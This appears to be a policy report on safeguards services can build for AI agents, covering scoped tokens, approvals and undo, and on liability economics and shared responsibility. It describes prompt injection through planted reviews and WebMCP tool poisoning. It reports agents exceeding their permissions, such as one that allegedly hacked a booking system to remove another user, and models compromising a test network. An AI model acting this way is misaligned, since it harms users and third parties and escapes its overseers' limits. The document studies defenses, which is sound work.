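Products that let a business build its own agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. They also tend to leave safety work to the customer. Seven of the 13 surveyed describe options for setting up protections but do not document whether the agent is isolated from other systems. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer protections as optional modules.

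In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business fills in a template, chooses the agent's tools and decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the product. Customers cannot inspect the model, and although HubSpot says an outside firm tested Breeze's security, it has not published the results.

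## What can a site or service do to make agents safer?

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to New York on Friday 12 March for under $400, and the booking site has no protections designed for agents. The agent logs in with the traveller's password, so it can do anything the traveller can, including cancel other trips. While comparing flights, it reads customer reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction to buy a gift voucher for a stranger. The agent ignores the instruction but picks 19 March by mistake. The site immediately charges the traveller's card for a non-refundable ticket. The confirmation page is slow to load, so the agent tries again and buys a second ticket. The site records only that the customer bought two tickets.

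The site's operator could have stepped in at several points. This table gives a rough judgement of what each safeguard can do.

| Safeguard | Against the agent's own mistakes | Against planted instructions | Against harm to the service or its other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit what a misused account can reach |
| Agent identification | Little | Little | Lets the operator slow or block an agent |
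| Separate interface for agents | Fewer misread pages | Less untrusted text in view | Fewer actions to abuse |
| Labels on strangers' text | Little | Strong, if the agent's software respects them | Little |
| Spending and rate limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the load |
| Approval on another device | Strong, if the person reads the request | Strong, if the person reads the request | Little, since a malicious user would approve |
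| Delay and undo | Strong, if someone notices in time | Cannot recall data that has already left | Protects the operator's data too |
| Logs | Help with repair | Help with repair | Help trace the source |

### Credentials that can do less

The booking site can issue the agent a token so that the agent never needs the traveller's password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, the agent sends the traveller to the site to log in. The site shows what the agent is asking for and, if the traveller agrees, issues a token with a list of permissions called scopes. The site then refuses any request outside those scopes. An agent with a token for searching and buying flights cannot cancel an existing trip, even if it misunderstands the traveller or obeys a planted instruction.

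The token can also expire after an hour, which makes it useless to anyone who steals it the next day. For more protection, the site can tie the token to a private key held by the agent's software, so that a thief would need both.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the effect of the access token from the model's behaviour. Five small models each ran 128 scenarios ten times, involving files, calendars, email and payments. In every scenario, the model read a malicious instruction and then chose an action. Hagverdiyev saved the resulting request and sent it unchanged to the service with a broad token and with scoped ones. With the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. None did with scoped tokens, although the models had chosen 2,054 actions outside their tasks.

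The zero is nearly true by definition, because the experiment counted an action as harmful if it fell outside the task's permissions, and a scoped token blocks exactly those actions. The more informative results are that the broad token let so many harmful actions through and that the scoped tokens never blocked a request the task allowed. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each scenario by hand, and no one could do that for every booking.

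*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way to automate this step. A small model read descriptions of office tasks at an invented company and predicted which of 15 permissions each task needed. Limiting permissions by department cut the risk of granting every permission by 27.9%, with more dangerous permissions weighted more heavily. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 made that mistake in 11% of tasks, but it gave unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

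A deployer would run a system like Noyan's, but the system can grant only the permissions that the service offers, and Railway offered PocketOS none limited to web domains. Even when narrow permissions exist, developers often request broader ones in case they need them later. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) gives the example of a calendar tool with full administrator access to a company's Google Workspace, which would let a planted instruction reach email and files as well.

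*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that even a well-chosen scope covers a type of action rather than the user's task. For example, an agent with permission to buy flights can book one for 19 March when the user asked for 12 March. The paper proposes deriving permissions from the user's request, so that the service can check the details of each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the request may be ambiguous, and that an attacker who manipulates it could obtain broader permission than the user intended. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate narrow permissions, and argues that evaluations should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

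### Identifying the agent

An OAuth token shows that a customer gave permission, but the site may also want to know whose agent is visiting. Any program can claim to be a particular company's agent, so the claim needs proof. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing a standard for this, known as Web Bot Auth. In their September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, it works like this:

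1. The agent provider publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. The site then applies its own rules, such as how many requests to accept from that provider.

Checking the signatures on agents' requests doesn't take a site much work, because a company that handles its traffic can do it. According to *web-bot-auth*, an online explainer, Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel already verify these signatures, and OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent.

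A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major write, it does not show that the agent is harmless or that the request is authorized, and it does not identify the user. A provider with a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

The signature may also cover as little as the site's name and the provider's address. Anyone who intercepts such a request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the address of the page and the type of request. Signing the contents, which in a flight booking would usually include the passenger and the date, takes a further step that the draft leaves optional.

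Signing is voluntary, so a site that protects only the agents it recognises will leave many others unprotected. Letting every customer undo a purchase is safer than offering this only when a signed agent visits.

### Interfaces built for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to services. A service publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. The agent chooses a tool and sends the inputs, and the service runs the tool and returns the result. A booking site could offer tools for searching flights and holding a seat but none for changing the account's email address.

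The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* applies the same idea to web pages. A page's own code provides the tools, so the user and the agent can work in the same window. With VOIX, the browser gives the model the actions and information that the site has listed in its pages, and the site's ordinary code carries out the action the model chooses.

An agent that uses such tools does not have to work out what each button does. Schultze and colleagues timed VOIX on 11 tasks against two agents that work from the page itself. VOIX finished every task, taking between 0.9 and 14.4 seconds. Perplexity's Comet took between 4.4 and 230 seconds and failed one task, and a research system called BrowserGym failed two. These results cover speed and reliability, but don't show whether agents did less damage. Chrome's plans for its WebMCP trial, in *Intent to Experiment*, likewise mention measuring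 tool use and delays.

The best evidence on safety is still the experiment in *The Agent in the Middle*, where the interface mattered more than the choice of agent. The experiment was about attacks on the website, so it does not show that a tool list would have stopped the agent from booking the wrong date.

A separate interface also gives attackers new targets. Many pages run code from other companies, for instance to show advertisements, and *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) shows that such code can change the tools on a page while an agent is using them. The most successful attacks stole data in up to 100% of trials, though they often disrupted the user's task, which might give them away. In May 2026, the WebMCP group agreed to begin an early security review but had not yet drafted a formal analysis of such threats, according to the W3C's *14 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026).

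The operator's main burden is upkeep. Schultze and colleagues warn that tools can stop matching the site as it changes. Choosing the right tools is also hard, because one that copies a single click saves the agent little, while one that completes a whole task fails when the user wants something slightly different. Browser support is uncertain too. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), Chrome was running a public trial of WebMCP in August 2026, and neither Firefox nor Safari had committed to it. An agent can also ignore the tools and use the ordinary page unless the site prevents this.

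### Marking what strangers wrote

A site's operator built the comment boxes, so it knows which parts of its pages strangers can write. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which the operator labels those parts and the agent's software replaces them with placeholders such as "user review" before the agent sees the page. An agent can usually book a flight without reading reviews, so it never encounters an instruction planted in one.

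If the task does require the reviews, the agent asks a second model, which reads the hidden text. The second model can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A malicious review might fool the second model, but that model can't pass on a sentence like "buy a gift voucher".

The researchers tested this with three leading models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, and the typical cost per task rose by between 5% and 84%. In a separate test, none of the planted attacks succeeded. Labelling took little work, as GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit each needed only 15 to 30 rules to pick out the untrusted parts of their pages.

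A model can label untrusted text without the operator's help, because strangers' text tends to sit in recognisable parts of a page, as *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) also found. Nikolić and colleagues had a model guess the labels from the page's structure alone. It missed none of the untrusted parts on Reddit, but 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Labels from the operator are considerably better, because an attacker needs only one missed part.

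Masking cannot protect an agent from false information written by strangers. A fake review could lead the second model to answer "yes" when the agent asks whether an airline gives refunds, and the agent might choose a flight because of it. Some tasks also need the actual words, such as finding out what feature a user has requested. In the researchers' system, the user must then approve the text before the agent sees it.

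Labels also need cooperation from the agent provider. WebMCP has a label for tools that return text written by strangers, but the agent still receives the text. Chrome for Developers describes the label as a signal that the agent should take extra care.

### Limits and approvals

If the booking site sets a total spending limit of $400 on the token, the agent cannot lose more than that there, however badly it behaves. The site can also give each order a number and refuse to charge for the same order twice, which would have prevented the second ticket. Rate limits, which cap the number of requests per minute, protect the site from overload. They also protect customers who pay per request, since an agent with a powerful key can run up what Lù and colleagues call "unexpectedly high expenses".

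These limits are easy to build but crude. A family buying five tickets will hit a limit meant for one traveller, and a limit high enough for the family does little to protect someone travelling alone. The site also has to count spending across the whole account, or an agent with two tokens can spend twice the limit.

Approval is more precise because a person looks at the actual purchase. The site holds the seat and sends the route, date and price to the traveller's phone. It takes payment only when the traveller approves on that phone, which the agent must not be able to operate. The site should write the message from its own records, because a message written by the agent will probably repeat the agent's mistake, and the traveller may approve a flight "on 12 March" that leaves on the 19th. Stating the action's effect also helps against hidden instructions like those Eykholt and colleagues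 got past human reviewers.

Asking for confirmation interrupts the user. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often the agent would have stopped to ask under different rules. Over 1,209 ordinary tasks, a rule requiring confirmation before anything hard to undo would have led to 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per task. That is reasonable for someone booking one flight, but an office worker whose agent does 50 tasks a day would get about 80 requests.

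The rule was better at catching attacks than at reducing interruptions. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 attacked runs. Their rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. In the other 11, the agent visited a web page after reading private data, which can leak the data through the page's address. Because the runs were recordings, nobody had to answer the requests, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have clicked "approve" without reading.

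The agent's own software can sometimes ask for permission less often. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that asks whether a particular piece of data, such as a date of birth, may go to a particular company, and remembers the answer. In the paper's tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to steal data and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 10%. An airline could not do this alone, because it cannot see what the agent sends to other companies.

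### Undo, and the records it needs

A booking site can build in a delay like Railway's by reserving the seat, waiting a day before making the ticket final, and letting the traveller cancel until then. The operator cannot sell the seat to anyone else in the meantime. Delayed deletion requires extra storage, and it is unwelcome when a customer wants private data gone at once.

A service has to provide its own way to undo an agent's actions. *Parallax* (2026) explains that an agent's software can copy local files before changing them, but cannot guarantee that it can reverse an action on someone else's service. Little research addresses this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments.

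Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action completely: a full record exists of how things were before, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A cancelled flight can fail the last condition because, even after the traveller gets a refund, the airline still has the passport number that the agent sent.

Restoring an old copy can itself cause harm. In tests on text files, it erased what someone else had written since. Merging the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to sort out overlapping edits. A booking site should therefore cancel only the mistaken purchase, because resetting the whole account to yesterday might also undo a seat change the traveller made this morning.

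Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. These grades are drafts made with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, Sufi kept 75 and rated most of the others harder to undo. A service can label its own tools in MCP as read-only or destructive, but it can't use those labels to say "the customer can cancel for a fee", which a traveller often needs to know.

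All of these measures depend on a log that the agent cannot edit. For each action, the site should record the account, the token, the agent provider if known, what changed, and whether a person approved it. The agent also needs its own token, because if it uses the traveller's password, the log cannot show which of them bought the ticket. Logs take up storage, and the operator must protect them because they contain private details such as travel plans.

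*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving each action a reference number that anyone affected can use to dispute it, including people who never used the agent. If the traveller's agent cancelled a companion's ticket, for example, the companion could dispute the cancellation without access to the traveller's account.

### The same flight with every safeguard

Suppose the booking site has all of these. The traveller logs in at the site and approves a token that can buy one ticket for up to $400 within the next hour. The agent signs its requests and uses the site's search tool, and its software hides the reviews, but the agent still picks 19 March.

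The site holds the seat and sends the details to the traveller's phone. If the traveller notices that the date is wrong, the mistake costs nothing. If the traveller approves without looking, the site issues the ticket. When the agent tries again, the site recognises the order number and does not charge twice. The traveller has until the next day to cancel. If nobody notices by then, the traveller has a ticket for the wrong week but can use the log to see how the mistake happened.

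### What a service still cannot do

None of the automatic checks caught the wrong date, because 19 March was within the budget and the token's permissions. The site did not know which day the traveller wanted. It could ask the agent to pass on the original request, but the traveller may have good reason to keep that private. For example, a traveller who wrote "Under $400, but I could go up to $600" would not want the company that sets the price to read it. VOIX deliberately keeps the user's conversation from the website. A service therefore usually cannot detect a misunderstanding, but it can limit the damage and give the user a chance to correct it.

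Small sites cannot build all of this. A family hotel with a booking page has nobody to maintain a tool list or run a system of scoped tokens. It can get some protection from its suppliers. The company hosting the site can check signatures, and the company selling the booking software can add a cancellation period for all its customers. What these larger suppliers provide by default therefore matters more.

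The safeguards also work only if the agent cannot break into the service and switch them off. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. But the models' cyber safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

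The test does not show that an ordinary agent buying a ticket could take over an airline's systems. But a token limit or a deletion delay works regardless of what the model decides only while the service's own security holds. Against a very capable model, an operator also needs backups that an intruder on its network cannot reach, and the operator still depends on the developer to train the model not to attack.

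## Why do many sites and services have little reason to protect agents' users?

Railway extended its deletion delay to the API only after Crane publicly criticised it. An operator pays for a safeguard, but most of the benefit goes to its customers and to people it has never dealt with. If the operator would bear too little of the loss to justify that expense, leaving the safeguard out can be a sensible business decision.

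### The least-cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could each have prevented an accident, the law should place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace fault with this simpler test and to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them and running the legal system. A company can therefore be the least-cost avoider without having done anything wrong. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) notes that the least-cost avoider can even be a third party that neither caused nor suffered the harm.

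An agent may visit dozens of sites in an afternoon, and its user can't negotiate with each of them about refunds and deleted files. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, the user and the sites would agree on who should take precautions.

The idea works best when one party's care is enough to prevent the harm. At PocketOS, either a recent copy kept elsewhere or a deletion delay at Railway would have prevented most of the harm, so it makes sense to ask which was cheaper. Scoped tokens need both parties, because the operator has to offer them and the customer has to choose them. If the law makes only one party pay for the harm, the other has no reason to do its part.

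### When a safeguard pays for itself

A business that looks only at its own costs will build a safeguard when

s × Δp × L > c

Here L is the size of the loss, Δp is how much the safeguard lowers its probability, s is the share of the loss that the business would bear, and c is what the safeguard costs. Setting s to 1 shows whether the safeguard is worth building for everyone taken together. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, under which a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm.

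In an invented example, a hosting company's customer would lose $100,000 if an agent deleted the customer's data. A deletion delay would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2% and cost $100 per customer per year. The expected saving is $1,800 a year (1.8% of $100,000), or 18 times the cost. But the company will build the delay only if it bears more than about 5.6% of the loss ($100 / $1,800).

| What the company would bear | Its expected saving per customer per year | Worth $100 to the company? |
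|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $1,800 | Yes |
| 10% of the loss | $180 | Yes |
| 1% of the loss | $18 | No |
| At most $20, under its contract | $0.36 | No |

This delay would be worthwhile for the company even if it bore far less than the full loss. Raising the cap from $20 to $6,000 would be enough, although a more expensive safeguard would need a higher cap.

Besides compensation, the share s includes cancelled subscriptions and the staff time spent recovering data. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and sellers would take the right amount of care even without liability. In the example, a well-informed customer would pay another $100 a year for the delay, so the company could build it and raise its price.

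This is a good argument for leaving the matter to the market, but it depends on customers understanding the risk. Crane has said that nothing on Railway's screen warned him how much his token could do. A customer who doesn't know about a danger won't pay extra to avoid it or choose a competitor that has dealt with it.

Some safeguards cost more than the losses they prevent, no matter who bears those losses. Suppose a volunteer runs a forum with 200 members, and an agent's mistake could destroy old posts that each member values at $300. The same reduction in risk would save an average of $5.40 per member a year, or $1,080 in total. If building and maintaining the delay costs $5,000 a year, a law requiring it would waste most of that money.

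### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

Real contracts can leave a company with as little to lose as the $20 cap does. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) limits the company's total liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months, and it excludes liability for lost data, even if Railway could have foreseen the loss. Customers must make their own backups. If Railway breaks its security promises and does not correct the problem or offer a reasonable plan within 30 days of a complaint, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. The agreement makes exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. These terms are for enterprise customers, so they may not have applied to PocketOS.

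Under the same agreement, however, customers can claim a credit for downtime. The credit is 10% of the monthly fee if the service is available for less than 99.5% of a month, rising to the whole fee below 95%. Railway therefore has a contractual reason to keep its service running, but hardly any to make deletions reversible.

On the agent's side, Cursor's *Terms of Service* limit its liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Customers who let Cursor run code they haven't reviewed also accept all the risks, including data loss. In June 2025, Cursor added a broader warning that users bear all risks of relying on its suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Liability limits are common, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists them for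 252 of 343 platforms, though the count is rough.

The companies have reasons to limit their liability. Cursor states that it would not offer the service without these limits. A host that earns $240 a year from a customer can't cover the loss of a $100,000 database unless it charges much more, and the customer can better judge what the data is worth.

Full compensation would also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell points out that victims have no financial reason to be careful if injurers always pay in full. A customer who would be compensated for every lost record might stop making backups. It is therefore reasonable for a contract to leave customers with part of the loss, but these contracts leave the company with almost none of it.

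### When protection costs the operator business

The cost c in the formula includes any customers or sales that a safeguard drives away. If an operator like Railway narrows what existing tokens can do, some customers' scripts will stop working the same day, and those customers will complain. The customers the change protects may never notice it.

If an operator limits only new tokens, its longest-standing customers stay exposed. Undo is easier to add because it doesn't have to break existing scripts, which is probably one reason Railway could make its change so quickly.

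Online shops that sell sponsored listings have another reason to hesitate, because they earn money when people look at their pages, and an agent may go straight to the cheapest suitable product. An interface designed for agents would make that easier. Amazon, for example, has a commercial interest in keeping other companies' shopping agents out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shop's advertising brings in $2 per order and that a safer interface would prevent 50 cents' worth of mistakes. The shop would lose money by offering the interface even if it had to pay for every mistake.

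A shop in this position may block agents and give security as the reason. Because that reason is sometimes genuine, false claims are hard to detect. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of delegating tasks to agents, proposes holding platforms responsible for "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" and for carelessness about the security of their own interfaces. The conflict is much weaker for a small retailer with no advertising to sell, since it benefits when an agent brings a buyer.

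### Harm to people outside the contract

The people who had booked cars from PocketOS's customers had no contract with PocketOS or Railway, so they could not have negotiated for a deletion delay or cancelled a subscription with Railway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of contracts, which divide losses between deployers and providers but do not settle what the harmed person receives.

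The harm may also be too small for anyone to sue over. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person had not chosen the agent and had no agreement with its provider, and a lawsuit would cost far more than a missed class. The gym does have a reason to keep its customers happy.

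A company that doesn't expect to be sued has little reason to fear liability, even if it would lose every case. In theory, courts can correct for this by raising damages. By Shavell's reasoning, if only one victim in ten recovers anything, damages of ten times the harm would restore the company's incentive to protect users, though someone would still have to bring the first case.

### Each party can wait for another

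*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that parties can take too little care even when the law always holds liable the one who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. This can happen when one party's care would be enough but neither knows the other's costs, so neither can predict whom a court will hold liable. The paper's example is two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning.

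Suppose the hosting company's safeguard costs $1,200 a year instead of $100, and either the company or its customer could build it. It is still worth building because it saves $1,800. But if each thinks there is an even chance that a court would hold the other responsible, each expects to save only $900, so neither builds it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this "the tragedy of common safety".

They find that fines work better than liability here, because each party pays for its own missing safeguard whether or not an accident happens. But they assume an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as companies' influence over their regulators.

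This argument applies fairly well to agents. A site often can't tell that an agent is visiting, let alone how careful its provider has been. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as "accountability diffusion", in which nobody is clearly responsible. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, the head of a security company writes that AI vendors almost always replied that the flaws its researchers reported were not their problem. According to the article, the vendors accepted responsibility for the model but not for prompt injection or weaknesses in browsers and websites. The article does not name the vendors, and its author's company works in the field, so it is weak evidence of how common such replies are.

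The designers of shared protocols face a similar complaint. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* reports that after researchers found structural problems in MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, Anthropic first responded that developers were responsible for implementing it securely. PointGuard AI sells protection against these risks and relies on a press report for Anthropic's response.

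That division of work is defensible. A protocol's designers don't run the services that use it, and they can't know whether a given tool reports the weather or deletes a database. Strict checks for every tool would burden harmless ones and might lead developers to use a less secure protocol. The developers of a service know what its tools do and can choose suitable checks.

The case for making individual sites responsible is much weaker when the flaw is in the protocol itself or in the sample code that developers copy. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed support the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the designers corrected such a flaw at the source, that one correction could replace thousands of separate ones. That would make the designers the least-cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

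### Would developers take less care if services had to pay?

If services had to pay for every mistake an agent made, developers and agent providers would bear none of the loss, so some would probably test less. Splitting every loss in half would not solve this, because each side would then gain only half of what its own care saved. Schäfer and Schönenberger prove more generally that fixed shares leave both parties with too little incentive to take care.

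Making liability depend on control can also discourage companies from exercising it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses the worry that companies could escape liability by failing to control the programs they operate. A developer might cite an agent's autonomy as an excuse, even though it designed the agent to be autonomous. The paper considers looking instead at what each party knew, what it could have changed and what resources it had. Similarly, a service operator that builds detailed controls for agents should not end up with more liability than one that builds none.

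The better solution is to judge each party by its own standard of care. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that under a negligence rule, an injurer who falls below the standard pays for the whole loss, but the victim bears it if the injurer was careful. Both then have good reason to be careful, provided the courts set the standard correctly. For agents, this could mean that a host pays if it deletes data without the required delay. If the host did provide the delay, the deployer or the agent provider would bear the loss, and so would still have a strong reason to prevent mistakes.

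Setting those standards will be difficult because, as Axios notes, norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Some losses will remain even when everyone is careful, because good models sometimes fail. Tort law has traditionally left the whole of such a loss with either the injurer or the victim. *Sharing Residual Liability* examines the benefits and limits of dividing it between them.

Less care by developers would not always be bad. If a site lets users undo a purchase for free, an agent can reasonably ask for fewer confirmations. But the same model works on sites where purchases are final, so a developer that relaxed its training in general would put users of those sites at risk. Nobody has tested how developers would respond to such duties, and they would still have to compete for customers who compare models' safety results.

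### Reputation, buyers and insurers

Companies often act quickly when a mistake embarrasses them. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how, in 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. After a public outcry, Amazon changed the software to block similar answers. In April 2025, Cursor's customer service chatbot invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Many customers cancelled, and Cursor's chief executive apologised, gave refunds and promised to label replies written by AI.

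In both cases, people could see whose product had gone wrong. It is harder to blame a service for a safeguard it never built. Haykel discusses how OpenAI's safeguards failed when its Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without a journalist's permission, but not whether the grocery site should have asked the customer to confirm. Bad publicity also tends to push services to act only after somebody has been hurt, and it helps if the victim can attract attention. A customer's request to Railway for scoped tokens, about two years before Crane's post, had much less effect than the post did.

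Large business customers can ask for protection before anything goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they surveyed had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance with general standards such as SOC 2, under which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. Business buyers commonly ask for these audits, which probably explains part of the difference. But an audit of data security may reveal little about what an agent can delete, and the survey covers agents, not the sites they visit. Even Railway's enterprise customers get a list of security controls in their contract but no compensation for lost data.

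In theory, insurers could do more to encourage services to take care. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful a company is, it can charge careful companies less, and they will then take the right amount of care. If it can't, full cover weakens the incentive, so insurers usually leave the company with part of the risk. Some safeguards that services can build are easy to observe. An insurer can test a deletion delay by deleting a file and trying to restore it, but it would struggle to predict how often an agent will choose the wrong folder.

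Compulsory insurance could also help when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause and so have little to lose. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before being certified.

However, a host that owes each customer at most $20 has very little liability to insure, so a discount on its premium won't persuade it to build safeguards. The customer's own insurer has a stronger reason to care, because it might have to pay the $100,000. It could charge more to cover data on a host that deletes files immediately, and the higher premium would warn the customer of the danger.

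## What does cloud computing's shared responsibility model offer?

Cloud computing's shared responsibility model is a published division of security tasks between a provider and its customer. It addresses disputes over who is at fault when security fails. For example, if a business rents computers from Amazon and a thief steals its data, the two companies may disagree over whether Amazon's computers or the business's setup was at fault. Several groups now want a similar division for AI agents.

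### Who does what in the cloud

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means protecting what they put there, including by deciding who can reach it.

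Where the line falls depends on what the customer rents. With EC2, which provides virtual machines, customers install the operating system's security updates themselves and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. With S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system, so customers only have to manage their data, its encryption and the permissions to use it. Google Cloud divides the work in much the same way:

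| What the customer rents | Example | Provider's tasks | Customer's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A virtual machine | Hardware, network, physical security | Most of the rest |
| A platform for running its own application | Google's App Engine | More of the technical controls | Its data, plus a share of application security and access settings |
| Finished software | Google Workspace | Most of the security work | Who may use it, and what they store in it |

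According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access, however much they hand over to the cloud provider. Sheck's *What is the Shared Responsibility Model in the Cloud?* (2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that an organisation can delegate the management of a risk but not accountability for it.

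Railway is a platform in this sense. Under the usual division, PocketOS was responsible for its token and its data, which is roughly what most of the Hacker News commenters thought. But the division only covers who operates a control that already exists, and Railway offered no token limited to web domains. Sheck advises customers to choose another provider when theirs has a gap they cannot fill, but this only helps customers who notice the gap in time.

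### Microsoft's version for AI services

Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for AI, with three layers. The platform runs the AI model, the application connects it to users and other software, and usage is what people do with it. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft runs the platform and the application for its Copilot products. A customer who uses the Azure OpenAI Service builds the application and has to protect it. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they leave the customer with the least to do.

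Responsibility for prompt injection is less clear. The AI shared responsibility model calls for a safety system in the application that inspects traffic to and from plugins and data connectors, which suggests that whoever runs the application should catch planted instructions. Yet Microsoft's general cloud page lists "mitigating prompt injection risks" among the customer's duties. A Copilot customer can restrict what Copilot reads, but did not build the inspection system and cannot repair it.

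Neither page assigns any responsibility to the website a plugin connects to. Amazon had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, got into data that the American bank Capital One kept on AWS. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News.

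Thompson got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. A program on an EC2 machine can request temporary credentials from an internal address, the metadata service. Thompson sent the firewall a request that made it fetch those credentials and return them, then used them to copy files from the bank's storage. This resembles prompt injection in that a program with legitimate access carried out an outsider's instructions.

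In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for moving to the cloud without an effective process for assessing the risks, and for being slow to correct this (OCC, 2020). The move had begun in about 2015, according to Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020). The fine was the first significant penalty of its kind over a bank's data breach, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) notes. The OCC's case was about the bank's own risk management, so it is weak evidence that AWS had done enough.

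In October 2019, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren blamed Amazon and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, arguing that Google and Microsoft already protected their customers against this trick. Amazon said the bank's firewall was at fault.

The $80 million went to the US Treasury, not to anyone whose data Thompson took. Capital One reportedly spent over $100 million on its response and later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action in which Amazon was a co-defendant. The settlement came to less than $2 for each American affected, before lawyers' fees.

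In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token before it can ask for credentials. Obtaining the token requires a type of request that a tricked firewall usually can't send. At first customers had to opt in to this version. AWS didn't make it the default on newly released types of machine until mid-2024, and customers can still switch the old version back on.

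### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. In spring 2024 criminals logged in to many of its customers' accounts with stolen usernames and passwords, some of which malware had collected years earlier. That June, Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that about 165 organisations might have lost data. They included Ticketmaster and the phone company AT&T, which lost about six months of call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers.

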